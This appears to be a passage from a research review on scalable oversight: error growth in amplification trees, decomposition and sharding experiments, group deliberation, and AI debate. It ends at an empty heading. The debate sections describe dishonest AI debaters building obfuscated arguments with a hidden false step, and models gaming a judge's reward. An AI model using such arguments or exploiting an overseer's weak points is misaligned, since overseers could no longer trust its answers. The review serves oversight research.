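| Levels combined | No shared errors | c = 5% | c = 10% | c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 0.0002% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 14% |

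Real values of c may be well above these. When errors are rare, c is roughly the correlation between two copies' errors. Errors in Kohli's panel of nine language models had an average correlation of 0.39, and with c = 0.39, three sub-answers would be enough to make the error grow. The comparison is crude because those models were often wrong and came from different developers. Copies of one model would presumably make more strongly correlated errors.

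The rule assumes that every sub-answer is essential. When some are not, b should be the total influence, which is the expected number of sub-answers that would each change the verdict if reversed. A reviewer who asks ten questions but would change her mind over only two of them is in much less danger from errors than one who depends on all ten answers.

It also assumes that c stays the same at every level, which is probably too optimistic. In the last column, shared mistakes account for about 2.0 of the 2.2 percentage points of error after one level. If three copies of the whole subtree split the question in the same way, about nine in ten of their failures will be shared, and voting at the next level will achieve almost nothing. Counting only the shared mistakes at the leaves, the error would go from 0.2% to 2%, then to 18% and 86%, so even a small c eventually makes the answer of such a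 tree unreliable. The b × c rule fits better if new mistakes arise at each level, for example because the copies split the question in different ways.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes on different checks are independent, which errs in the opposite direction by overstating the error rate when one misconception causes several mistakes. Suppose 1% of reports use the materials test that the reviewer doesn't know is unreliable, and all ten checks in those reports depend on it. She gets all ten checks wrong in 1% of reports, so her verdict is wrong 1% of the time, not 9.6%. Correlation between mistakes on different questions under the same node can therefore keep the error from growing, even though correlation between copies that vote on the same question makes voting useless. We can't distinguish these two cases using a single figure for how correlated a model's errors are.

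### Votes that help at first and then hurt

Voting steadily hurt the judge who was right only 40% of the time on every question. On a mix of questions, voting may help at first and then hurt. Suppose a copy has an 85% chance of getting each question right in the easy half of the mix and a 40% chance in the other half, where the questions are misleading. Suppose also that the copies' mistakes on any given question are independent.

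| Votes | Easy questions right | Misleading questions right | All questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 94% | 35% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% | 64.5% |
| 21 | nearly 100% | 17% | 58.7% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 2% | about 51% |

The first few extra votes raise overall accuracy because they improve accuracy on the easy questions more than they reduce it on the misleading ones. Once nearly all the easy questions are answered correctly, further votes only make wrong answers to the misleading ones more likely, and overall accuracy falls toward 50%, the share of easy questions. Accuracy is higher with three votes than with one but lower with 21 than with three, so whether voting appears to help depends on which numbers of votes a test compares.

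An overseer could choose the best number of votes by testing different numbers on questions with known answers. The result would apply only to a similar mix of questions, and a deeper tree may well contain a different mix. She could also accept an answer only if all three copies agree and treat the rest as unresolved. In this example she would accept 45% of the answers and be right about 76% of those. That is better than 64.6%, but most of the wrong answers she accepts are to misleading questions on which all three copies made the same mistake.

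### Questions on which every copy fails

Reliability amplification is not meant to handle questions that nearly every copy gets wrong. Proponents of amplification treat these as a separate problem, security amplification, which aims to make such questions harder to find. They measure security by the effort needed to find a failure rather than by how often a random question causes one, because a system trained to please an overseer will in effect search for her weaknesses.

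The proposed method keeps any one copy from seeing the whole input. If a persuasive but unsound argument would fool anyone who read all of it, the overseer can give each copy a single step and ask whether that step's conclusion follows from its premises. A trick would then have to work even after the argument was split up and passed on by copies that don't know its overall purpose.

Splitting a question can remove a shared error as well as pass one on. All of the reviewer's copies might trust the unreliable materials test if she asked them whether the tests were sound. But if she asked one copy when the laboratory last calibrated its equipment and another how often that kind of equipment needs calibrating, she could discover the problem. This works only if the copies can answer the smaller questions and she thinks to ask them.

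Small pieces have a drawback, because some of what people know comes to mind only when they see something whole. A translator who reads a full sentence notices an ambiguity that someone given one word at a time would miss. Critics argue that the same applies to understanding what a person wants. Copies who see only fragments would read their instructions too literally, and large pieces would bring back the weaknesses that splitting was supposed to remove. The proposer of the method later concluded that the method could not work on its own.

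### Answers that reproduce themselves

In a deep tree, every answer a copy reads was written by another copy of the same person. Some features of an answer may therefore spread from one level to the next. If reading gloomy answers makes her write a gloomy answer, gloom at one level is likely to appear at the next. Researchers call a set of answers an attractor if reading answers from the set tends to produce more answers in it. After a small departure, later answers return to the attractor, so it probably looks more like an exaggerated form of an ordinary human tendency than a strange message copied word for word.

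Suppose, for illustration, that a copy who reads a balanced answer has a 2% chance of writing a slanted one, while a copy who reads a slanted answer has a 95% chance of writing another. In a chain where each copy reads one answer, 2% of answers are slanted after one level, 15% after ten, and 29% in the long run. If three copies vote independently at each level and the majority answer is passed up, only 1.1% are slanted after ten levels. But once a slant has won a vote, it lasts about 138 levels on average instead of 20, because at least two of the three copies must write balanced answers at the same level to remove it.

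Defenders of HCH reply that human research works the same way, since people read what others have written and build on it. If a faithful imitation of a group of researchers would drift into a bad pattern, the researchers themselves presumably would too, so the imitation is no worse than the researchers.

The tree is not quite comparable to a research community, because it consists of copies of one person rather than many kinds of people. Someone who works on a problem for years also remembers far more than she could write in a short message to a copy, and she doesn't have to produce an answer every day. Defenders suggest imitating a whole group and giving each copy more time. Both changes would probably help, but a varied group working for long periods would be much harder to imitate.

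Attractors matter most on questions where progress depends on a change of perspective. If the reviewer starts with an unproductive perspective, every copy starts with it too. She can ask a copy to look for arguments that might change her mind, but the copy will use that same perspective to judge which arguments are worth passing on.

### Copies as a bureaucracy

A large tree of copies resembles a large organisation, and large organisations often handle hard questions badly. But Christiano and colleagues expect copies to be easier to coordinate than human staff, because they have no rival interests and can work one after another when a task doesn't divide into parallel parts. The collaboration also doesn't need to be efficient, since a team of ten that does only 10% better than one copy still gives the model something to learn from.

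Critics with experience of growing organisations doubt that rival interests are the main problem, because they have seen start-ups of about 20 people struggle to coordinate even when everyone wanted the company to succeed. They think the main shortage is of good ways to divide a problem so that people can solve the parts separately and the results still fit together. Judging the results is also difficult. A reviewer who knows too little about materials testing to tell a real expert from a fluent impostor will also struggle to tell which of her copies has learned enough to tell them apart.

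One reply is that she need not divide the question at first. She can pass it unchanged to many teams, have other teams look for flaws in their work, and spend 99% of the effort on checking. Training the model on the results would keep the effort from multiplying at every level. The critics answer that she would still have to know which checks to ask for. If she overlooks one, her copies will probably overlook it too, and she can't find the gap by watching them work unless she already knows what is missing.

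The critics' point seems strongest for omissions, because a vote can correct wrong answers but can't add a question that nobody asked. The calculations above don't account for omissions, since they start from a complete list of ten checks.

### Whether the parts need to understand the whole

Another challenge to amplification is that a system of well-meaning parts need not do what those parts would want. A person following written rules for moving symbols around can help carry out a computation she doesn't understand, and her good intentions don't affect what it does. Similarly, if no copy in a tree sees how the pieces fit together, none can notice that the result is wrong or harmful.

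The critics also question how much such a tree can accomplish. Suppose each copy works for one day, starts out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening. Inventing an advanced method for training neural networks takes a grasp of calculus, which no copy has time to acquire. It is hard to see how any number of these copies could invent such a method, unless they were carrying out somebody else's program without understanding it.

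A network that plays Go might choose slightly better moves the longer it runs. One could train a second network to jump straight to the opinion the first reaches after 100 steps, run the second network for longer, and repeat. But if the first network's opinion stops improving at some point, further rounds will only reproduce that opinion, because the training doesn't use the results of games. Programs such as AlphaGo avoid this problem by learning from the results of finished games. A tree of copies judging an engineering report has no such results to learn from, so extra rounds can help only as much as longer thinking by the same person would.

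Proponents accept that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes, but they expect people who think for long enough to reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. They also agree that well-meaning copies could set up a harmful process without realising it, and they aim to use only ways of combining copies that avoid this. Both sides think the dispute is about how far people can break difficult thinking into small pieces, and the proponents have suggested settling it by experiment. The five artificial tasks can't settle it because, as Christiano and colleagues say, a program did all the splitting, so the results don't show whether people can divide up a realistic question.

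## Experiments in which people or models share out an evaluation

In Ought's 2020 experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, people split up the work of evaluating claims about film reviews they had not read. Each judgment covered only one step of an argument. The experiment appears to be the most direct test of deliberation depth with human judges.

An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it, for instance that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and argued for it even if they thought it was false. A second expert picked quotes from the review to undermine that argument.

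At depth 0, participants saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw short quotes for and against it. At depth 2, the first expert split the claim into sub-claims, each with its own quotes. Some participants judged whether the quotes supported a sub-claim, and others judged whether the main claim would follow if all the sub-claims were true. At least four people gave a probability for each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

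| Depth | False claims caught | True claims wrongly rejected | All claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 of 26 (100%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 55% |
| 1 | 24 of 26 (92%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 65% |
| 2 | 24 of 25 (96%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 69% |

(Depth 2 has two fewer claims because Ought left out arguments with too few judgments on some step.)

The perfect record at depth 0 is not very informative, since rejecting nearly everything will catch every false claim. Access to some evidence clearly helped. The gain from depth 1 to depth 2 was a couple of claims, and Ought says the results don't show whether the two depths differ.

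The pass mark also changed between depths. At depth 1, a step passed if the 30th percentile of its judgments was above 69%. At depth 2, the 1st percentile, almost the lowest judgment, had to be above 23%. Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping false acceptances rare. The choice of pass mark mattered more than the extra level. With a different setting at depth 2 (the 25th percentile above 50%), the method accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and still rejected 12 of the 24 true ones.

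Requiring every step to pass makes it hard for a true claim to be accepted. Arguments at depth 2 averaged 4.2 steps. If each step of a sound argument had an independent 80% chance of passing, about 39% of sound arguments would pass, close to the 42% that did.

Ought examined the nine false claims that passed under the second setting. In eight of them, judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim said that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but the excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review, and a quote can't show what the review leaves out.

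Short quotes could also mislead. One review called a film's activists "kids" and "brats", which made them sound like high-school students. The full review made clear they were older, but the evidence was too scattered to fit into a 200-character quote. Critics of amplification expect this problem when copies see only fragments. Ought thought that larger trees would help with indirect evidence, which contributed to 6 of the 12 rejections of true claims.

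The design favoured depth 2, because the experts were told to choose claims that suited a depth-2 argument and some depth-2 judges could see more text than depth-1 judges. These advantages make the small gain less impressive. Two levels are also too few to show whether accuracy would keep rising, level off or fall at greater depths.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) found that extra depth lowered the scores of recursive language models, in which a model handles a long text by writing code and can pass parts of the work to further model calls. On a simple task of finding a fact in a long text, DeepSeek v3.2 was right 100% of the time without recursion, 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2. Kimi K2 scored 100% without recursion and 90% at both depths. On a second benchmark, going from depth 1 to depth 2 lowered DeepSeek's score from 42.1 to 33.7 and Kimi's from 60 to 55. The paper attributes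 the drops on the simple task to the models over-engineering a solution to a problem that needed no splitting. The scores on that task are all multiples of five, which would fit a test of only 20 questions, so the exact sizes of the drops may not mean much.

### How much reaches the root

A tree can also fail by losing information on the way up. In *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, Rong He (2026) calculated how many of the facts found at the leaves reach the final answer when AI agents summarise one another's work.

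Suppose the leaves produce N findings. An agent that receives b findings writes a summary, and each finding makes it into the summary with probability

r(b) = C × b^(−δ)

Here C is the chance that a finding survives when it is the only one, and δ measures how quickly that chance falls as the number of findings grows. If a single agent reads everything, its yield, meaning the expected number of findings in its answer, is N × r(N), or C × N^(1−δ).

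Now arrange the agents in a tree with k levels, so that each agent reads b = N^(1/k) findings. A finding has to survive k summaries, and the yield is

N × r(b)^k = N × C^k × b^(−δk) = C^k × N^(1−δ)

because b^k = N. Smaller batches make each summary more complete, but each finding has to get through more summaries, and these two effects cancel exactly. What remains is one factor of C per level. C can't be more than 1, so extra levels never increase the yield. No two agents do the same work in this model, so nothing can restore a lost finding, as extra votes can in reliability amplification.

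Rong He estimated C from records of AI agents doing research on the web. In 550 cases a search returned a single result, and the agent's next turn referred to it 57.1% of the time, so C is 0.571. The estimate of δ, from other data on the same agents, is 0.34. Each extra level also requires an agent to write a brief for the agents below it, and an analysis of 1,012 runs of multi-agent systems suggested that about one brief in 16 goes wrong. If the work that follows a misunderstood brief is treated as lost, the factor falls from 0.571 to 0.536. Two levels then deliver 53.6% of what a single agent would, three deliver 28.7%, and four deliver 15.4%.

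Depth has a benefit that can outweigh this loss. The agent at the root keeps what it reads for the whole task, whereas the agents below it finish and their working notes disappear. If each item the root reads has probability ε of being wrong, the root avoids all errors with probability

(1 − ε)^(N^(1/k))

A single agent reads all N items, but the root of a two-level tree reads only √N summaries. The table applies the formulas to 100 findings with a 2% error rate. The last column shows the quantity Rong He maximises, which is yield multiplied by the chance of avoiding errors.

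| Levels | Findings in the root's answer | Chance that the root reads nothing wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 82% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 91% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 94% | 1.7 |

Two levels are best here, and three would be best for 10,000 findings. If k could take any value, the optimum would satisfy

ε × N^(1/k) × ln N / k² = ln(1/0.536)

The left side is the reduction in errors at the root from a little more depth, and the right side, 0.62, is the resulting loss of findings. With constants measured on real systems, the best depth was two levels for a typical session and three for the largest 1%. The best depth grows very slowly with the size of the task, reaching nine levels for 10^16 findings. Depth can also save money, because each agent rereads a shorter record of its work. For the same cost, two levels return more than a single agent once a task has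 more than about 400 findings.

Rong He lists several idealisations. The model uses the same C and δ at every level, although an agent's report is a different kind of thing from a search result. It assumes that findings survive independently, whereas real summaries tend to drop related findings together. It treats one wrong item at the root as total failure, which is too harsh. C also counts a result as lost even when the agent was right to ignore it, as with an irrelevant web page. A single curve also doesn't fit all the data. When a search returned between 5 and 41 results, agents referred to about a third of them in the next turn, regardless of the number. Crowding had a strong effect only over a longer period.

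The conclusion also holds only if every summary loses some information. If an agent could summarise up to eight findings without loss, a tree that gave each agent eight findings would lose nothing at any depth.

For an overseer, the more serious problem is the assumption that errors made at lower levels disappear with the agents that made them. In the examples of iterated amplification, errors passed upward. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a summary of ten findings is wrong whenever one of those findings is wrong. Each summary is then right 82% of the time, and all ten are right only 13% of the time, the same as for a single agent reading all 100 findings. The second level would lose information without reducing errors. The case for two or three levels therefore depends on the middle agents catching wrong findings, and the study did not measure how often they do.

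### Sharing out a checklist

An overseer can also give each judge less to evaluate without making the tree deeper. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) tested this on long checklists in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*. One checklist had 116 criteria for grading an attempt to replicate a piece of research. Human experts had already graded the same attempt. In one condition, a language model judged all the criteria in a single call. In another, the researchers divided the criteria among separate calls to the same model, which they call sharding. Each call still included the full submission.

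They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Number of criteria | One judge | One judge with a larger budget | A separate judge for each criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 32 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
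| 116 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

Separate judges agreed with the experts about equally well however long the checklist was. Giving the single judge a larger budget and telling it to work through the criteria one at a time helped on short lists but not on the longest. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that the single judge is limited by the number of verdicts it has to give at once, not by a shortage of computation. They describe the budgets as equal, but in this test the single judge could write at most 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while 116 separate judges could write up to 1,500 each. The separate judges probably used little of that allowance, because they only had to return a verdict.

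Dividing the list as finely as possible was not always best. With a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging the criteria in groups of 32 gave a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for one criterion at a time and 0.70 for a single judge. Grouping also needed about a twenty-third as much input as judging one criterion at a time, because each call has to include the whole submission.

Sharding helps only when the task is too large for a single judge. On legal documents, where the experts were lawyers, it raised Opus 4.8's score from 0.61 to 0.66. On a list of 22 questions about the reliability of clinical trials, it raised the score of the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, from 0.34 to 0.42 but did not help the stronger models. On a task of checking up to 64 separate code patches, a single judge did well, and dividing the patches made the results slightly worse.

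The researchers also tried adding a level, in which one call split each criterion into two to four smaller checks, other calls answered those, and a final call combined the answers without rereading the submission. This raised Sonnet 4.6's agreement from 0.74 to 0.86 on the research checklist. But compared with plain sharding, it lowered agreement in 7 of the 11 combinations of dataset and judge tested. Agreement fell by 0.15 for Opus 4.8 on the legal documents and by 0.17 for Sonnet 4.6 on the clinical trials. On the trials, the smaller checks made the judges less likely to answer that a report gave no information, even when that was the experts' answer.

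In a single study, dividing a checklist among more judges usually helped or did no harm, but splitting its items further usually made results worse. A final call that could reread the submission might have done better, so the harm may have come from how the answers were combined rather than from the extra level itself.

In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), four models judged how well a reference text supported an answer, either claim by claim or as a whole. On one set of questions, judging the whole answer was more accurate for all four models, by between 7 and 16 percentage points. The difference came from answers with only partial support, where the gap was as large as 33 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, checking claim by claim did better. One possible reason is that checking each claim reveals false statements but not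 omissions, which Ought's judges also tended to overlook.

### When people talk before they decide

The judges in these experiments worked separately. Judges who discuss a question first can correct each other's mistakes, but they can also talk each other into the same mistake.

*When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) reports two experiments with pairs of students. In one, 40 pairs judged whether statements about geography were true, first alone and then together. Koriat deliberately included statements that most people get wrong, such as that Lima is west of Miami (it is slightly east). On statements that most people got right, discussion raised accuracy from 79.5% to 88.8%. On those that most people got wrong, it lowered accuracy from 34.1% to 21.1%. Confidence rose in both cases. When the students answered alone afterwards, they were still right on only 25.7% of the misleading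 statements. The other experiment, in which 40 pairs judged which of two irregular lines was longer, showed the same pattern.

Koriat's explanation is that people with similar experience draw on a shared pool of clues. Each person recalls only a few of them, so some people recall clues that point away from the common answer. When two people combine their clues, they have a more representative sample of the pool, so if most of the pool is misleading, they move towards the wrong answer. Confidence adds to the effect. When two students disagreed about geography, they chose the more confident student's answer 65% of the time, and on misleading statements the students who were wrong tended to be more confident.

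Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, found something close to the opposite. They put 250 students in groups of five, which judged 32 statements about politics and general knowledge by majority vote. Some groups could chat for up to three minutes before voting, and others voted without talking. They classed a statement as hard if fewer than 40% of students had leaned towards the right answer beforehand, and as easy if more than 60% had. The last column of the table shows how often a majority would be right, calculated as if five people with the accuracy in the third column voted independently.

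| Statements | Chat | Individual votes right | Group decisions right | Expected from independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | No | 33% | 22% | 20% |
| Hard | Yes | 44% | 44% | 39% |
| Medium | No | 52% | 52% | 54% |
| Medium | Yes | 57% | 56% | 63% |
| Easy | No | 77% | 92% | 92% |
| Easy | Yes | 81% | 83% | 95% |

Talking doubled the groups' accuracy on hard statements but lowered it from 92% to 83% on easy ones. Burdea and Woon suggest that discussion pools scattered knowledge when a question is hard and creates confusion when it is easy. Confusion can't be the whole explanation, because individual votes on easy statements were slightly more accurate after a chat. Talking probably also turned independent mistakes into shared ones. Between 65% and 70% of votes were unanimous after a chat, compared with 15% to 20% without one. When everyone votes the same way, a majority of five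 is no more accurate than one person. This hurts the group's accuracy a lot on easy statements, where a majority of independent votes would have corrected most individual mistakes. It does no harm on hard statements, where a majority of independent votes would have been less accurate than a single vote.

Koriat compared pairs with individuals, while Burdea and Woon compared groups that talked with groups that only voted. This difference doesn't remove the conflict between their results, because the groups that talked also did better on hard statements than individuals who had not talked, at 44% against 33%. In both experiments, people who had not yet discussed the question were right about a third of the time, but discussion lowered accuracy in Koriat's experiment and raised it in Burdea and Woon's.

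What probably matters is why people were wrong. Koriat's geography statements exploit a distortion that many people share, such as picturing South America directly below North America. Someone with the same distorted picture has nothing to correct it with. On many of Burdea and Woon's statements, a single fact could settle the question. One statement placed the 1896 Olympics in Rome, and every group that discussed it answered correctly, perhaps because somebody remembered that they took place in Athens. Other discussions went badly. Every group that talked about whether 90% of Americans wanted stronger background checks on gun sales got it wrong. (The fact-checkers at PolitiFact rated the claim true.)

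Group size may also have helped. If each person independently has a one-in-three chance of being right, at least one member will be right 87% of the time in a group of five, but only 56% of the time in a pair.

A group needs only one member with the right answer if that member can prove it. Researchers who study group problem-solving call this "truth wins". According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* (2022), it happens when people share the concepts needed to show conclusively that an answer is right or wrong. The strength of the argument then matters more than the speaker's confidence. University courses may often meet this condition. In *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?* (2020), students answered questions in class before and after discussing them with each other, and their accuracy improved on both initially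 easy and initially hard questions. Koriat's students could not prove an answer, since they had no map for the geography questions and nothing to measure the lines with.

Hearing other people's reasons may also have a different effect from hearing only their conclusions. Burdea and Woon contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Morton, Piovesan and Tyran, in which participants learned how others had voted but could not talk to them. Knowing the votes helped on easy questions and hurt on hard ones, as in Koriat's experiments.

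Copies of one reviewer share even more clues than two students at the same university, so a discussion among them will probably go as Koriat found unless one copy can produce something the others can check, such as a calculation or a page reference. The reviewer could ask for that evidence along with each verdict. She can't limit discussion to questions where it is safe without first knowing which questions are misleading. According to Koriat, people fail to identify these even when warned that some questions lead most people to the wrong answer.

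## Debate: long arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, which gives each a reason to look for evidence that the judge can check. Under the original proposal, developers train both systems on the judge's verdicts, and whatever one debater gains the other loses. Each should therefore learn to find the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge has to settle only that point.

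*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. A coder submits a large change to a program, and a critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step. The critic disputes a step that calls a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the installed version differs from the documentation. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

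### The tree behind a debate

The possible debates about a claim form a tree in which the two sides take turns. Suppose a proposer claims that design A is the better flood barrier. A critic can attack its load calculations or its materials tests, and the proposer has two possible replies to each attack.

| The critic attacks | The proposer cites | Judge's probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
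| Load calculations | An independent recalculation | 80% |
| Load calculations | The designer's reputation | 40% |
| Materials tests | A repeat of the tests | 60% |
| Materials tests | The laboratory's certificate | 30% |

The proposer chooses the better reply to each attack, which gives 80% for the calculations and 60% for the tests. The critic expects this and attacks the tests, so the claim ends up at 60%. This is minimax, with the judge's opinion as the evaluation function. If the repeat tests were worthless and the judge should have given that reply 10%, the claim's correct value would be 30%. Misjudging that one reply would have reversed the verdict, and the proposer would have chosen the reply because the judge overrated it.

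Errors may therefore grow in debate as they do under minimax, but debate only partly resembles a game search. A chess program scores many leaves and passes the scores back up the tree, whereas a debate follows a single path. With ten options at each of six turns, the judge sees only one of a million leaves. That leaf gives the minimax value only if both debaters already know which lines of argument win. If they don't, the verdict can be wrong even if the judge would have judged every leaf correctly.

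Arguments also share premises, so they are not independent the way sibling positions in a P-game are. If half the possible arguments about the barrier rely on the same wave measurements, they will tend to be sound or unsound together. This is a form of local similarity, which seems to protect chess programs from pathology. But a judge who misunderstands the measurements will misjudge all of those arguments.

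### Does another round help?

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) reports an experiment that built such trees with language models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, more than 52,000 texts in all. After each line of argument, a weaker model judged how likely the solution was to be right. The researchers then chose solutions by a softened form of minimax, in which the proposer picks the highest-scoring of several random solutions and the critic picks the lowest-scoring of several random critiques.

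When the judge rated solutions to programming problems without seeing a critique, choosing the highest-rated ones lowered accuracy. Adding a critique fixed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on visual puzzles, but on mathematical proofs written in the proof-checking language Lean, it lowered accuracy and made the proposer win more often. This might be because the proposer speaks last in a rebuttal, so a false statement there goes unanswered. The experiment did not test this explanation.

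The main experiment used only 28 questions. Choosing the strongest critiques and rebuttals had no clear benefit over choosing random ones, so most of the gain came from having another round. On the Lean problems, letting the proposer think longer worked better than debate.

A similar pattern appeared in training in the mathematics experiments of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where a model trained on a judge's scores alone kept earning higher scores while its true accuracy peaked and then fell. Training by debate could reduce this problem. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat hearing from a single AI adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. They also raised the worry that a critic from the same family of models as the judge might overlook the same errors.

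### One false step among a thousand

Debate was supposed to work even when the full argument is far too long to read, because the debaters would go straight to the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

One example of an argument with a flaw nobody can find uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. In one version of the example, a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range from 2 to the number's square root into 1,000 intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If she could always pick the right interval, she could keep dividing it until she had factored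 the number.

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and argues for two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second must be false, because F is false. If A is false, the second is automatically true in formal logic. The debater then defends each statement the same way, using a new statement with an even chance of being true. Each level doubles the number of steps but leaves exactly one false step at the bottom. The table shows how often 20 random checks would find it.

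| Levels | Steps at the bottom | Chance that 20 checks find the false one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 63% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.06% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.002% |

Suppose that half of all arguments with 1,024 steps are sound and the other half have one false step. If a judge checks 20 steps of an argument and finds no error, the chance that it is sound rises from 50% to only 50.5%. She would have to check about 910 steps to reach 90%. She could instead reject every argument of this length, but she would also reject the sound ones.

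The honest debater can say, "I can't find the flaw, but I know there is one," but the dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. In the RSA example, the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is so hard that failing to find a factor means very little. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't expect this example to defeat debate. But an expert's suspicion often comes from having solved many similar problems, and that experience is hard to explain to a layperson.

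Random checks work better when an argument's conclusion can still hold despite a few false steps. If a conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of the steps are false, 20 random checks of a failed argument will find a false step about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we may be able to trust only arguments that are small enough or robust enough for random checks to expose a fatal problem. They believe many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

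The same problem arises in iterated amplification when an overseer splits a question into parts that the model can't answer. Barnes pointed out in the discussion that a bad decomposition leading to a wrong answer can look just like a good one unless someone expands the whole tree.

### What happened when people debated physics

Barnes and Christiano discovered the problem by running debates between people on physics questions, such as how icebergs, a circular train track or a ball on a string would behave. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they needed the debaters' help.

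Dishonest debaters initially won by being evasive or vague, so the researchers changed the rules. Each side had to state explicit claims, and the debate continued on one disputed claim at a time. A debater could also cross-examine the other side about an earlier statement. Because the researchers couldn't save a copy of a human debater, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement answered instead. This made it harder for debaters to change the meaning of a vague statement later.

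These rules did not stop obfuscated arguments. As far as the researchers could tell, they could construct one for every physics question they were studying, and they found no fix. They did not report how often such arguments fooled judges, and Barnes said they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

The honest arguments had a related weakness because a mistake in any one of many nodes could ruin the conclusion. Two of them already had about 30 nodes each with less than half the tree written out. At the bottom of the tree, the two sides often disagreed only slightly, and the largest gap was about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, and few people can reliably tell 99% from 96%. If an argument has 60 independent steps that must all hold, 99% confidence in each gives 55% confidence in the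 conclusion, while 96% gives 9%.

Earlier proofs that debate works avoided the problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the flaw. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an alternative without this assumption. One debater writes out the entire argument in steps that a person can judge, the other points to a false step, and the judge checks that step. This works because every step is visible, but the argument can be extremely long. If an argument has 1,000 parts of 1,000 steps each, the debater must write a million steps. Writing only the 1,000 parts and then expanding the disputed one would take 2,000 steps, but this brings back the problem of choosing the part with the flaw.

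### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, a protocol that doesn't require anyone to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, defends an answer, and the estimator, Bob, only has to state reasonable probabilities.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice declares that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into a few sub-questions.
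3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the sub-questions.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random using Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the question above. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she declared, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks the sub-question on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-question.
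6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining question, and Alice gains or loses according to how the judgment compares with Bob's probability.

The stakes grow by a fixed factor in each round, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. This correctly makes the main claim certainly false. If Alice picks a sub-claim and declares Bob's 90% too low, she will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1 each time, but she will lose 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing.

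Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can guarantee herself a certain minimum reward, whatever Bob does, if she can answer every question in her tree and the tree is stable in a sense explained below. They also prove that, for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has one that keeps her average reward close to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Lying therefore lowers her reward, even when her arguments are obfuscated or unstable.

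Bob doesn't need much more computing power than Alice if each question has few sub-questions. With q sub-questions, the computation he needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three sub-questions and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs his strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find a good Bob some other way.

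### Why the argument has to be stable

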